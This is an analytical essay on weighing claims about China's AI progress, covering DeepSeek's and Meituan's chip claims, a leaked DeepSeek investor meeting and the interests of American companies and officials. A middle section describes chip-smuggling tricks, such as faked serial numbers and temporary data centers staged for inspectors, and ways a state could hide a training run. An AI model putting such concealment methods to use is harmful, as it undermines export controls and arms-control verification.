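In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, and soon afterwards it secretly expanded its own biological weapons program. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. Its institutes employed civilian scientists and did some real medical research. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so a photograph of an institute could not establish its purpose.

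In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from the city's military biological laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several eminent American scientists found that plausible. Western governments understood the size of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. By then tens of thousands of people had worked in the program. Analysts searching for a secret factory would have missed Biopreparat's institutes, because the buildings themselves were not secret.

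### What an AI rival gains from each

A company that boasts may win customers, investors and respect. If it credits its results to weak or Chinese-made chips, it also makes American export controls look useless. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a Chinese state outlet said that "breaking through U.S. tech restrictions is not impossible," according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

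A company with banned chips has reason to hide them, because admitting it has them could expose its suppliers and bring sanctions. Concealment can also help a government avoid tighter controls. American officials wrote their 2022 rules without realizing that Nvidia could quickly adapt its chips to comply. Former officials told CSIS that by December 2022 the administration knew China was still buying chips nearly as good as the banned ones. It restricted those chips ten months later. Chinese buyers would have had more time to buy them if Washington had known less about what they were getting.

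A single false statement can both bluff and conceal. Suppose a company trains a model on smuggled Nvidia chips and says it used Huawei's. An analyst who believes the claim will overrate Huawei's chips and undercount the smuggled ones. These errors partly cancel in an estimate of China's total computing power, but both mislead anyone trying to predict what would happen if the smuggling stopped.

Chinese companies don't hide everything well. In June 2026 the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported that big Chinese companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's restricted B300 chips without middlemen. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, listed the story among its editors' picks.

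### Testing a claim

Outsiders can sometimes reproduce a result, such as a benchmark score that a developer chose to publish. Reproducing a result is the best check on whether a method works, but a poor check on which hardware was used, because a developer can train much the same model on Nvidia's or Huawei's chips. An analyst can also compare a claim with known chip supply. This can show that a claim is false if it would require more chips than factories have made, but it can't show that a claim is true.

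Evidence also deserves more weight when it is hard to fake. A developer would find it very hard to fake an open-weight model that beats all others on tests written after its release, but could easily lie about which chips trained it. Finally, a statement that hurts the speaker deserves more belief than one that helps, provided the analyst works out whom the speaker was addressing.

### Did DeepSeek use only H800s?

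DeepSeek wrote that it trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023 but could never legally sell the H100 there. DeepSeek would therefore have had a reason to lie if it had used H100s.

DeepSeek's claim that it used 2,048 H800 chips is consistent with the supply. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year when the H800 could legally be sold there, though that figure includes other products. DeepSeek's chips, worth about $90 million, would have been about 1 percent of those sales.

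The model's engineering supports DeepSeek's account more strongly. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of its methods get the most out of chips with slow links between them. A team with H100s would have had much less reason to do this difficult work. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) reports a calculation that the methods could achieve the stated efficiency on 2,048 H800s. It found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded export controls, but could not confirm the company's account. Testing that account would have required buying the same chips and rewriting DeepSeek's low-level code, and would have shown only that H800s could do the job.

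Nvidia's internal records also provide some support. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) quoted a record that put V3's full training at 2.788 million H800 hours. DeepSeek had published the same figure, so whoever wrote the record may have copied it. But Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek make its training more efficient, and they were better placed than most outsiders to notice if it was using chips other than H800s. The chairman wanted stricter controls, so proof that DeepSeek had used H100s would have helped his case more.

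Most of the evidence against DeepSeek concerns its other chips. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, said DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Some Chinese news reports said DeepSeek trained R1 with H100s. Reuters' sources also said DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of one American AI company had alleged. Nvidia responded that its review had found "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100," according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*.

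DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s even if all these reports are true. Whether it used H800s or H100s hardly matters for estimating capability, because the H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the same number of chip-hours gives about the same training compute. The type of chip matters much more to an official who wants to know whether the export controls were working. The $5.6 million cost figure was not a bluff, since DeepSeek stated what the figure left out.

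The accusations about DeepSeek's later models are more serious. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Two months later, a senior American official made the same accusation in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew. The official added that the government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that might reveal its use of American chips. That is quite possible, but it means that the absence of such signs could not count against the accusation.

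V3 very probably ran on H800s, as DeepSeek said. DeepSeek has likely used banned chips since then, although the public evidence for that comes almost entirely from anonymous sources.

### Meituan's 50,000 Chinese chips

On June 30, 2026, Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 as the world's first trillion-parameter model trained and run entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that the company did not name the chipmaker. Meituan had come late to AI and its delivery margins were shrinking, so it stood to benefit considerably from being first.

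The technical description that accompanies the download, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, is vaguer than the announcement. It refers to "AI ASIC superpods" and millions of accelerator-days of training but doesn't include the number of chips or the manufacturer's name. An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular kind of work, and the term also covers some American AI chips.

Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that three Chinese chip companies, Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX, quickly confirmed that their hardware supported the model. This shows that the finished model runs on their chips, but not that it was trained on them, since the companies could have said the same of a model trained on Nvidia's. Huawei made a similar statement about DeepSeek's V4 in April. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for some of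 V4's training, but nobody has shown that it used them for the expensive first stage. A true statement of support can therefore work as a bluff if readers remember it as a claim about training.

Cunningham tried to work out which chips Meituan had used. The company said each had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. That seems to rule out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128, and point to the older 910B, which has 64. According to XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, others infer that the chips were 910Cs, because each of a 910C's two pieces of silicon has 64 gigabytes. In that case, Meituan may have counted each piece as a chip and had only 25,000 finished chips.

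Whether the cluster had 50,000 910Bs or 25,000 910Cs, its computing power would be about the same, roughly 19,000 H100 equivalents, because a 910C is essentially two 910Bs in one package. Enough chips existed, since 25,000 910Cs would be about 4 percent of the 650,000 in ChinaTalk's count. Cunningham estimates that the training run would have taken about 33 days on 50,000 910Bs. He considers Meituan's account feasible and consistent, though outsiders can't verify it.

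Meituan could easily have afforded to fake the claim by training the model on rented Nvidia chips and crediting Chinese ones. The run took about 10^25 operations. At 35 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak, that is about 8 million chip-hours, or $16 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. Exposure would have been a bigger worry than money, because the engineers and the chip supplier would have known.

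Meituan's claim is probably true, but it reveals less about Chinese chips than it seems to. The company didn't disclose how long the run took, what utilization it achieved or how much time it lost to failures. The claim would be true whether the run took one smooth month or four troubled ones, but an analyst would estimate the capability of Huawei's chips very differently in each case.

### The leaked DeepSeek meeting

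In late July 2026, a purported transcript of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and investors spread on the Chinese internet. Momentum Works published part of it in English as *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), with a warning that Liang had not confirmed it.

DeepSeek's reaction is the best evidence that the leak is genuine. Within days the company suspended a second round of fundraising, in which it had hoped to raise at least 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion). The suspension came partly from Liang's frustration at the online reports, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). A company facing a forgery would more likely have denied it, which is easy to do. But Liang could have been just as angry about a real meeting that somebody had misreported.

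Some odd mistakes in the text also suggest a real recording. An investor mentions a coding agent catching up to the "MILES/office level," and Liang replies that the "office" target is fairly certain but the "MIS" one is not. Momentum Works explains Miles as DeepSeek's own training software, which makes little sense in context. More likely, "office" is a mishearing of Opus, and "MILES" and "MIS" are mishearings of Mythos, both Anthropic model lines. A forger would have had no reason to include mishearings. If this reading is right, Liang was fairly confident of reaching Opus's level but unsure about Mythos's, and an analyst relying on the English text would have missed this.

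A genuine leak can still contain wrong numbers. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* summarizes minutes in which DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. The 16,000 Huawei chips that Liang reportedly mentioned would account for 8,000 to 10,000 of those, so the two figures are compatible. But they conflict with the estimate by SemiAnalysis, which in early 2025 attributed chips equivalent to about 24,000 H100s to DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund. If DeepSeek received most of its 20,000 in 2026, it can't have had 24,000 a year earlier, unless the hedge fund kept many of them or SemiAnalysis counted too many. It is also unclear which two months the minutes mean, because accounts date the fundraising anywhere from May to July.

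Liang reportedly said that four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's recent ones. Cunningham finds this reasonable for running finished models, and perhaps slightly unfair to Huawei, since he puts that ratio at about three to one. He puts the ratio for training at eight or ten to one. An analyst who used Liang's ratio to estimate how much training DeepSeek could do on its Huawei chips would overestimate it by at least a factor of two.

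Liang was speaking to investors, which matters in judging whether he was candid. According to the minutes, DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, a larger gap than the 2 to 8 months in most published tests. A founder selling shares would not normally exaggerate his company's weakness. But Liang blamed the whole gap on computing resources while asking for money to buy more, so a large gap could have helped him raise it. His remark that all the new money would not pay for a model on the scale of the largest American ones is harder to explain as a sales pitch.

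Liang's most revealing remark was about banned chips. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports him saying that larger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips." The admission would have been damaging in public, but he made it in a private meeting, where he had some reason to exaggerate to reassure investors that the company would not run short. Still, he had little reason to invent a legal risk that those investors were about to share. The remark makes it more likely that DeepSeek uses smuggled chips, but "some" is too vague to help estimate how many.

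ChinaTalk also asks who in the audience would have wanted to undermine Liang. Whoever leaked the document may have chosen what to include. A company or government can also plant a leak, but this one is unlikely to have been planted, since it interrupted DeepSeek's fundraising and gave Washington an admission about banned chips.

### Could a large AI project stay secret?

The larger a project is, the harder it is for a state to hide. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could repeat the main training run of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days. At the same rate, a run of 10^27 operations, about 40 times larger, would take about 570,000 chips six months. Nvidia's GB300 trains eight to ten times as fast, so the larger run would need far fewer of them. Epoch AI's figures for the Horinger and Colossus 2 data centers imply about 1.8 kilowatts of IT power for each 950DT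 and 2.15 kilowatts for each GB300.

| Secret training run | Chips needed | IT power | Share of estimated supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of Kimi K3 in 49 days | 50,000 Ascend 950DT | 90 MW | 3% of Huawei's 2026 output |
| 10^27 operations in six months | 570,000 Ascend 950DT | about 1,000 MW | 38% of Huawei's 2026 output |
| 10^27 operations in six months | 57,000–71,000 GB300 | 120–150 MW | about a quarter of all smuggled compute |

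These figures leave out experiments, which usually take more compute than the final run. They also hold only if the larger cluster works as efficiently as the smaller one. Even so, the last two rows show that smuggled chips, which are hard to count, would also make a secret project much smaller and easier to hide.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking AI chips and their supply chain, which they expect to be more reliable than hunting for secret data centers. Many of their methods, such as having inspectors count chips and install cameras, need the rival's cooperation. Without that cooperation, an intelligence agency has to rely on whatever the rival fails to hide.

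Electricity use would reveal only the largest projects. A one-gigawatt site would use slightly more power than all the data centers in the city of Ulanqab combined, and it would need new power lines and substations. Officials might claim it was an aluminum smelter, since a big one uses about as much power, but a smelter also needs ore deliveries and produces metal. A 90-megawatt site would look like any other industrial customer. Scher and Thiergart also think it would be hard to tell training from other work by electricity use.

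Satellites could find a new gigawatt campus by its cooling equipment, but a secret project doesn't need a new building. The Soviet Union hid weapons work inside medical institutes, and China could hide a training run inside a known commercial data center. Distributed training can also split a run across several sites, as it reportedly did for Kimi K3. Scher and Thiergart worry that a developer could combine even groups of about 5,000 chips for a large run, so they would monitor the chips.

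A project that took more than a third of Huawei's output would be hard to hide from Huawei's other customers, who are already short of chips. Smuggled chips are harder to detect. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched trade records and identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy roughly 750 H100e, about 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute. C4ADS had only six months of records and counted only chips named in the documents, so its total was bound to be low.

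Inspections of buyers can miss smuggling. CSIS describes smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarizes an account from The Information's sources, who said smugglers installed the chips in data centers in countries that allowed them, waited for the inspection, then dismantled everything and shipped it to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* reports that Nvidia called this "far-fetched" and said it had received no tips about such "phantom datacenters." However, Nvidia would not have noticed if the smugglers did it well.

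People are probably the best source. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, and both can reveal a project's purpose as well as its existence. AI researchers also change employers and publish papers, so outsiders may notice when a whole team goes quiet. DeepSeek couldn't keep an investor meeting private, but investors had much less to fear from talking than employees of a secret state project would. Biopreparat's staff kept its purpose from the West for about fifteen years.

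Cyber espionage could reveal the most, because a developer's internal records show how many chips it is using and how well its new model performs. Outsiders know little about how often such espionage succeeds. When the American official said DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were in Inner Mongolia, the claim could have come from a hacked network, an informant or a guess, and the public had no way to tell which. A careful rival would keep its most sensitive computers off the internet and might leave false records where it expected intruders to look.

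Figures from public researchers give a rough idea of detection rates. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of chip smuggling, and it has located just under half of the world's AI computing capacity, though much less of China's. These rates don't apply directly to a secret state project, because a government would hide its work more carefully than a company building an ordinary data center, but intelligence agencies also have better satellites than researchers, as well as informants and hackers.

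The detection rate determines how much an analyst can learn from finding nothing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret project, and that a search would find a gigawatt campus 80 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent:

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.02

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret AI project, and a search that would find such a project 80 percent of the time finds nothing. The chance falls to about 2 percent. If the project is small enough that the search would find it only a quarter of the time, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. These figures are invented, but an analyst who reports no sign of a secret project should give both the starting estimate and the chance that the search would have found one. A gigawatt campus full of Huawei chips would probably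 be discovered before it finished training a model. Sixty or seventy thousand smuggled Nvidia chips, spread among ordinary commercial data centers, might stay hidden until an employee talked.

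## Discounting sources that gain from a large or small gap

During the missile gap dispute, the US Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and it usually gave the highest estimates of the Soviet ICBM force. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest. Their figures were much closer to the truth, but officials sidelined their dissents, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*.

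Each service was an interested source, meaning a person or body that gains money, budget or a policy it wants if people believe its claim about a rival. Interest probably influenced the figures, but they don't show that anyone was lying. Air Force officers had spent their careers preparing to fight with bombers and missiles, and may have sincerely expected Soviet officers to want the same weapons. Interest also doesn't explain most of the error. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its August 1960 figure of 150 launchers was closer to the Air Force's 200 than to the Army and Navy's 50. The Army and Navy had reason to estimate low, and their figure was still at least five times too high.

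Dividing the Air Force's forecasts by a fixed number to correct for its interest would have failed within a few years. Its 1961 forecast for mid-1963 was about 2.7 times too high. Dividing its next long-range forecast, of 600 to 900 launchers, by 2.7 would have given about 220 to 330. The Soviets built 1,371, and the Air Force's forecast was the closest, even though it was the service with the most to gain from a high number.

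### Who gains from which claim

Unlike launcher counts, claims about Chinese AI don't fall on a single scale from low to high. A source can say that China's models are strong and its chips are weak, and may need both to be true.

| Claim about China | Who gains if Washington believes it | Who gains if Washington rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Its models are close to the best American ones | companies seeking contracts, subsidies or lighter regulation; Chinese companies seeking customers | officials who say their policies keep America ahead |
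| Its government is racing to AGI | companies and investors that want a national AI program | advocates of cooperation with China; the Chinese government |
| Its own chips are few and weak | advocates of export controls | Nvidia and other chip sellers; Huawei |
| Its models depend on smuggled chips and copied outputs | American developers that want protection from copying; advocates of tighter controls | Nvidia; Chinese developers |

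Advocates of export controls have reason to describe a rival as dangerous enough to restrict but dependent on American chips. Chip sellers have reason to say the rival's own chips are good, because if they are, a ban would only send Nvidia's customers to Huawei. Chinese companies also have mixed interests. DeepSeek rated its V4 model well above where CAISI's tests put it, but its founder reportedly told investors that the company was 12 to 18 months behind and short of chips.

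### Selling the race

In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, began telling US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project." He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace, according to a New Yorker investigation that Transformer cites. Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that when officials asked for his source, Altman answered, "I've heard things." One official looked into the claim and concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." Landymore takes this to mean that Altman made it all up, but the quotation doesn't show that, since Altman may have believed the claim.

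The officials had reason to doubt Altman's claim whatever his motive, because he was describing an enormous project and could not say how he knew about it. China's State Council did publish an AI plan that July, but it set a goal of leading the industry by 2030 and was not a crash program to build AGI.

Some people at OpenAI saw that rivalry between governments could bring in money. That same year Greg Brockman, another founder, raised the idea of having world powers bid against one another for the company's technology. Jack Clark, then its policy director, described a prisoner's dilemma in which "all of the nations need to give us funding." OpenAI's leaders dropped the plan after employees threatened to quit.

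The best-known official call for an AGI race is in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, published in November 2024 by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress would give leading AI, cloud and data center companies multiyear contracts and funding, and the Pentagon would give their supplies a national priority rating. Yet the commissioners themselves found that the United States led in AI models and total compute and, with its allies, in advanced chips, and they described China's success in AI as mixed.

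Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found only a handful of references to AGI in the commission's full, nearly 800-page report, all in passages recommending the American program. Commissioner Jacob Helberg's remark that China was racing toward AGI therefore had no published evidence behind it. Obsolete also found that the commission called OpenAI a model and cited a nonexistent product, "ChatGPT-3." These mistakes suggest that no specialist checked the text, but they aren't evidence about what Beijing is doing.

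Helberg has advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the Pentagon and has won contracts there worth up to $10 billion. His tie to Palantir is a good reason to ask him for evidence, but it doesn't explain why the other commissioners agreed with him. They may simply have thought AGI was too important to risk coming second.

Technology companies have also used the Chinese threat to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." Meta has spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China," according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a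 need for speed to 'beat China'*. Marc Andreessen, the venture firm's co-founder, has said that policymakers who favor regulation change their minds when he brings up China. In its 2025 advice to the White House, OpenAI cited China to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the model's scores "concerning." Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he blamed bans on new data centers and proposals for federal approval of new models, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." His evidence was accurate but limited. K3 had taken first place in a blind test of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website or app that users see.

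But Sacks had drawn the same lesson from DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and he had favored light regulation for years. He would probably have made the same recommendation if K3 had come fifth, so an analyst can't use it as evidence about the gap. The gap doesn't settle the question of regulation either. Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China regulates its AI companies heavily, yet they have kept close to the leaders.

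### The argument over chips

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the most detailed case by an American developer for tighter controls. Anthropic published it on May 14, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip exports. In its first scenario, the United States closes the loopholes in chip sales and cloud access, cracks down on distillation, and has a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese developers nearly catch up. Chinese developers undercut Anthropic on price, and Anthropic accuses several of them of copying its models, so it would gain commercially from the policies it recommends.

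Anthropic, however, doesn't fit the usual picture of a company citing China to avoid regulation. In June 2026 it proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Its critics think the proposal serves a different interest, because rules that a big company can afford to follow may keep out smaller ones.

Anthropic's claims about distillation vary in strength. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports the company's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Only Anthropic has the records of those exchanges, but OpenAI and Google have reported copying on their own platforms. Their reports are separate evidence, though both companies share Anthropic's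 interest.

How much the copying helped is much less certain. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that American models were six to nine months ahead and would be about 18 months ahead without distillation. He gave no calculation. Eighteen months is also the midpoint of the range Anthropic promises for the American lead if Washington adopts its policies. Account logs can show that a company copied, but measuring how many months it saved would require comparing similar models trained with and without the copied data.

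Chhabra also thought it "very possible" that China would be ahead if there had been no export controls. He had coordinated the Biden administration's technology strategy toward China, so he was judging his own work as well as supporting his employer's position.

Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 percent of its revenue. Its argument has some force, since a ban does give Huawei customers who would rather buy from Nvidia. But Nvidia gains if officials think Huawei is already a strong competitor. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the Trump administration approved sales of the H200 in December 2025 partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a viable rival. Six months earlier, the Commerce Department had said that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that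 year. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because officials may have expected rapid growth. But the low figure made the controls look effective, and it was easier to justify loosening them once Huawei was seen as a strong rival.

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wants to keep the controls, tested his conclusion with assumptions unfavorable to it. His high scenario assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate he had found. Huawei's chips would still have provided only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make 800,000, so the number McGuire chose as an exaggeration was about right, and his conclusion holds even at that number.

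McGuire's reading of Beijing has been less accurate. When China refused Nvidia's weaker H20 chips, he thought it was almost certainly bargaining for better ones. Washington then offered better ones, and Chinese regulators delayed those too, at least through May 2026. Someone who thinks China badly needs American chips will find it hard to believe that Beijing would turn them down.

### Officials who grade their own policy

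In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced CAISI's first comparison of Chinese and American models by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." His department also enforces the export controls, so a large gap reflected well on its work. The American models did better on almost every benchmark, but "dominates" covers a lot that CAISI hadn't tested. CAISI also went beyond its own details when it said in its headline that DeepSeek lagged on cost. Its support was that one American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

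An official could just as easily read too much into the results for Kimi K3. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 performed "significantly below" the leading American models, but they had tested only hacking and called the results preliminary. Quoting that phrase as a verdict on Chinese AI would make the gap look too large. Six days before the report, Sacks had made the gap look too small by citing a coding leaderboard. Both results could be accurate, because K3 was better at building web pages than at breaking into browsers.

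Lutnick has also faced the opposite suspicion. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* reports that critics have asked whether his friendship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, weakened oversight of chip sales, though their question isn't evidence that it did.

Choosing which tests to publish can bias the record even if every published test is honest. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked about press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some model assessments. He also objected that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. If officials released a test only when the Chinese model did badly, the average published lag would be too long. Nobody has shown that they did this, and Khanna, as an opposition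 politician, gains from suggesting mismanagement. His letter is also inconsistent, saying in one place that CAISI's director resigned in July and in another that the White House ousted him.

Congress can have an interest in reporting a small gap. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The chairmen wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security," especially hacking. Their first recommendation was to build an "American Alternative" to cheap Chinese open-weight models. Building one would presumably bring help for American developers.

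The chairmen's main public evidence came from an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. The description matches what Anthropic published that month about GLM-5.3. A five-month lag hardly refutes a six-month one, and Epoch AI's hacking index puts the same model 6 to 7 months behind. The chairmen are more persuasive about the danger. They say that anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, so its skills may matter more than how long ago an American model had them. The committees also received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex, and their evidence there may be better than what they could publish.

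### Calling it another missile gap

People who doubt a warning about China often compare it to the missile gap. Obsolete did so in 2024, after the commission's recommendation, and its criticism of the evidence was sound. It also said that China might be rushing to build AGI after all. But a reader could easily conclude that Chinese AI was not a close competitor, which does not follow from the commission's lack of evidence about Beijing's intentions.

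Obsolete later added a comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, about Steve Hsu's impressions from meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in technology, so his report that nobody there was racing deserved extra weight. He said nobody would risk a billion dollars on one training run without enthusiastic support from the top. Two months later DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run had cost less than $6 million. Hsu may have been right that there was no state project, but a Chinese company had got close to the leaders without one.

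A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists dismissed the "frothier warnings" of an AI gap because the United States and its allies led in chips, influential research and talent. The lead in chips has lasted, but the talent argument looks weaker now that Graylin puts China's share of the world's AI researchers at about half. The article also advised governments to collect intelligence vigorously and not become complacent, which is better advice than the missile gap comparison alone.

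Even the history in these comparisons can be unreliable. The Bulletin repeats a statement by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, that the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four ICBMs. The September estimate gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers, and the figure of four comes from later analysis. Ellsberg's version suggests that officials at the time knew the size of the Soviet force much more precisely than they did.

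The missile gap comparison is most useful for claims about things nobody outside China has seen, such as a secret AGI project. In 1960 Americans were arguing about Soviet launchers they had not photographed, and better photographs ended the argument. Testers can check a claim about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 by running the model, so calling their result a new missile gap gives no reason to doubt it.

Sources that play down the race also have interests. Transformer, which says the story of a US–China race is overstated, drew on a forthcoming paper whose co-authors include its own editor and a researcher who calls the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction." They worry that the race is undermining cooperation on AI safety, which looks easier if Beijing isn't racing. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is a foundation that, by its own account, supported think tanks behind the export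 controls and has close links with Anthropic. Its interests therefore don't all favor playing down the race, and its disclosure makes them easier to judge.

Graylin dismisses the race for a different reason. He says AI companies and their investors promote it because they want lighter regulation and government money. Yet he puts the gap between the best models at two to three months, which is smaller than many of those companies claim. His argument that export controls have failed depends on the gap being small. As he discloses in his article, he has spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China.

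Some replies to Anthropic address only its motives. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* accuses the company of scheming for favorable regulation "regardless of the merits" of its complaints about theft. An analyst estimating the gap still needs to assess those merits, because Anthropic could be anxious and self-interested and have counted the fraudulent accounts correctly.

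Dismissal can do as much harm as alarm. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that before K3 appeared, American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Its headline overstated China's progress, since K3 was still well behind at hacking. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks, although K3 trailed two American models on the index it cited. Counting from the release of a model that K3 hadn't matched gives only the shortest possible lag.

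### When the interested source is right

Sources that gain from a large or small gap often know the most. Air Force officers understood missiles, Nvidia knows whom it sells to, and only a developer can see who is copying its model. An analyst who ignored such sources would lose most of the evidence on chips and would still have to rely on people with interests of their own.

A source's financial interest can also result from its beliefs. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay on the race to AGI. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. It gains if governments and companies act on his argument, but someone who sincerely believed that argument would have made the same investments.

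To discount a claim is to give it little weight, which is different from believing its opposite. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defense contractor would say China is close behind 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. An analyst who began with even odds should raise the probability that China is close behind to only 53 percent after hearing the contractor say so. If the contractor instead said that China was far behind, the analyst should lower it to 33 percent. The statement against the contractor's interest is stronger evidence, but the self-serving one never makes the claim less likely.

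### Checking an interested claim

An analyst should first establish what a source wants people to do, and whether it would want the same thing if the gap were twice as large or half as large. This works better than sorting sources into companies, officials and independent experts, because Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI are all American AI companies but want different policies and gain from different claims.

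Statements that go against the speaker's own interest deserve the most weight. Huawei's public roadmap shows that the two chips it planned for 2026 have lower peak speeds than the one it was already selling. Huawei wants customers to buy its chips, so it had no reason to invent that. In the podcast with Chhabra, Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, said that China would have very capable models even without distillation. OpenAI also wants action against copying, so she was weakening her own company's case. Anthropic told lawmakers in written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025) that DeepSeek had probably obtained its H800 chips before the rules banned them. Anthropic advocates tighter controls, and alleging smuggling might have helped its case more.

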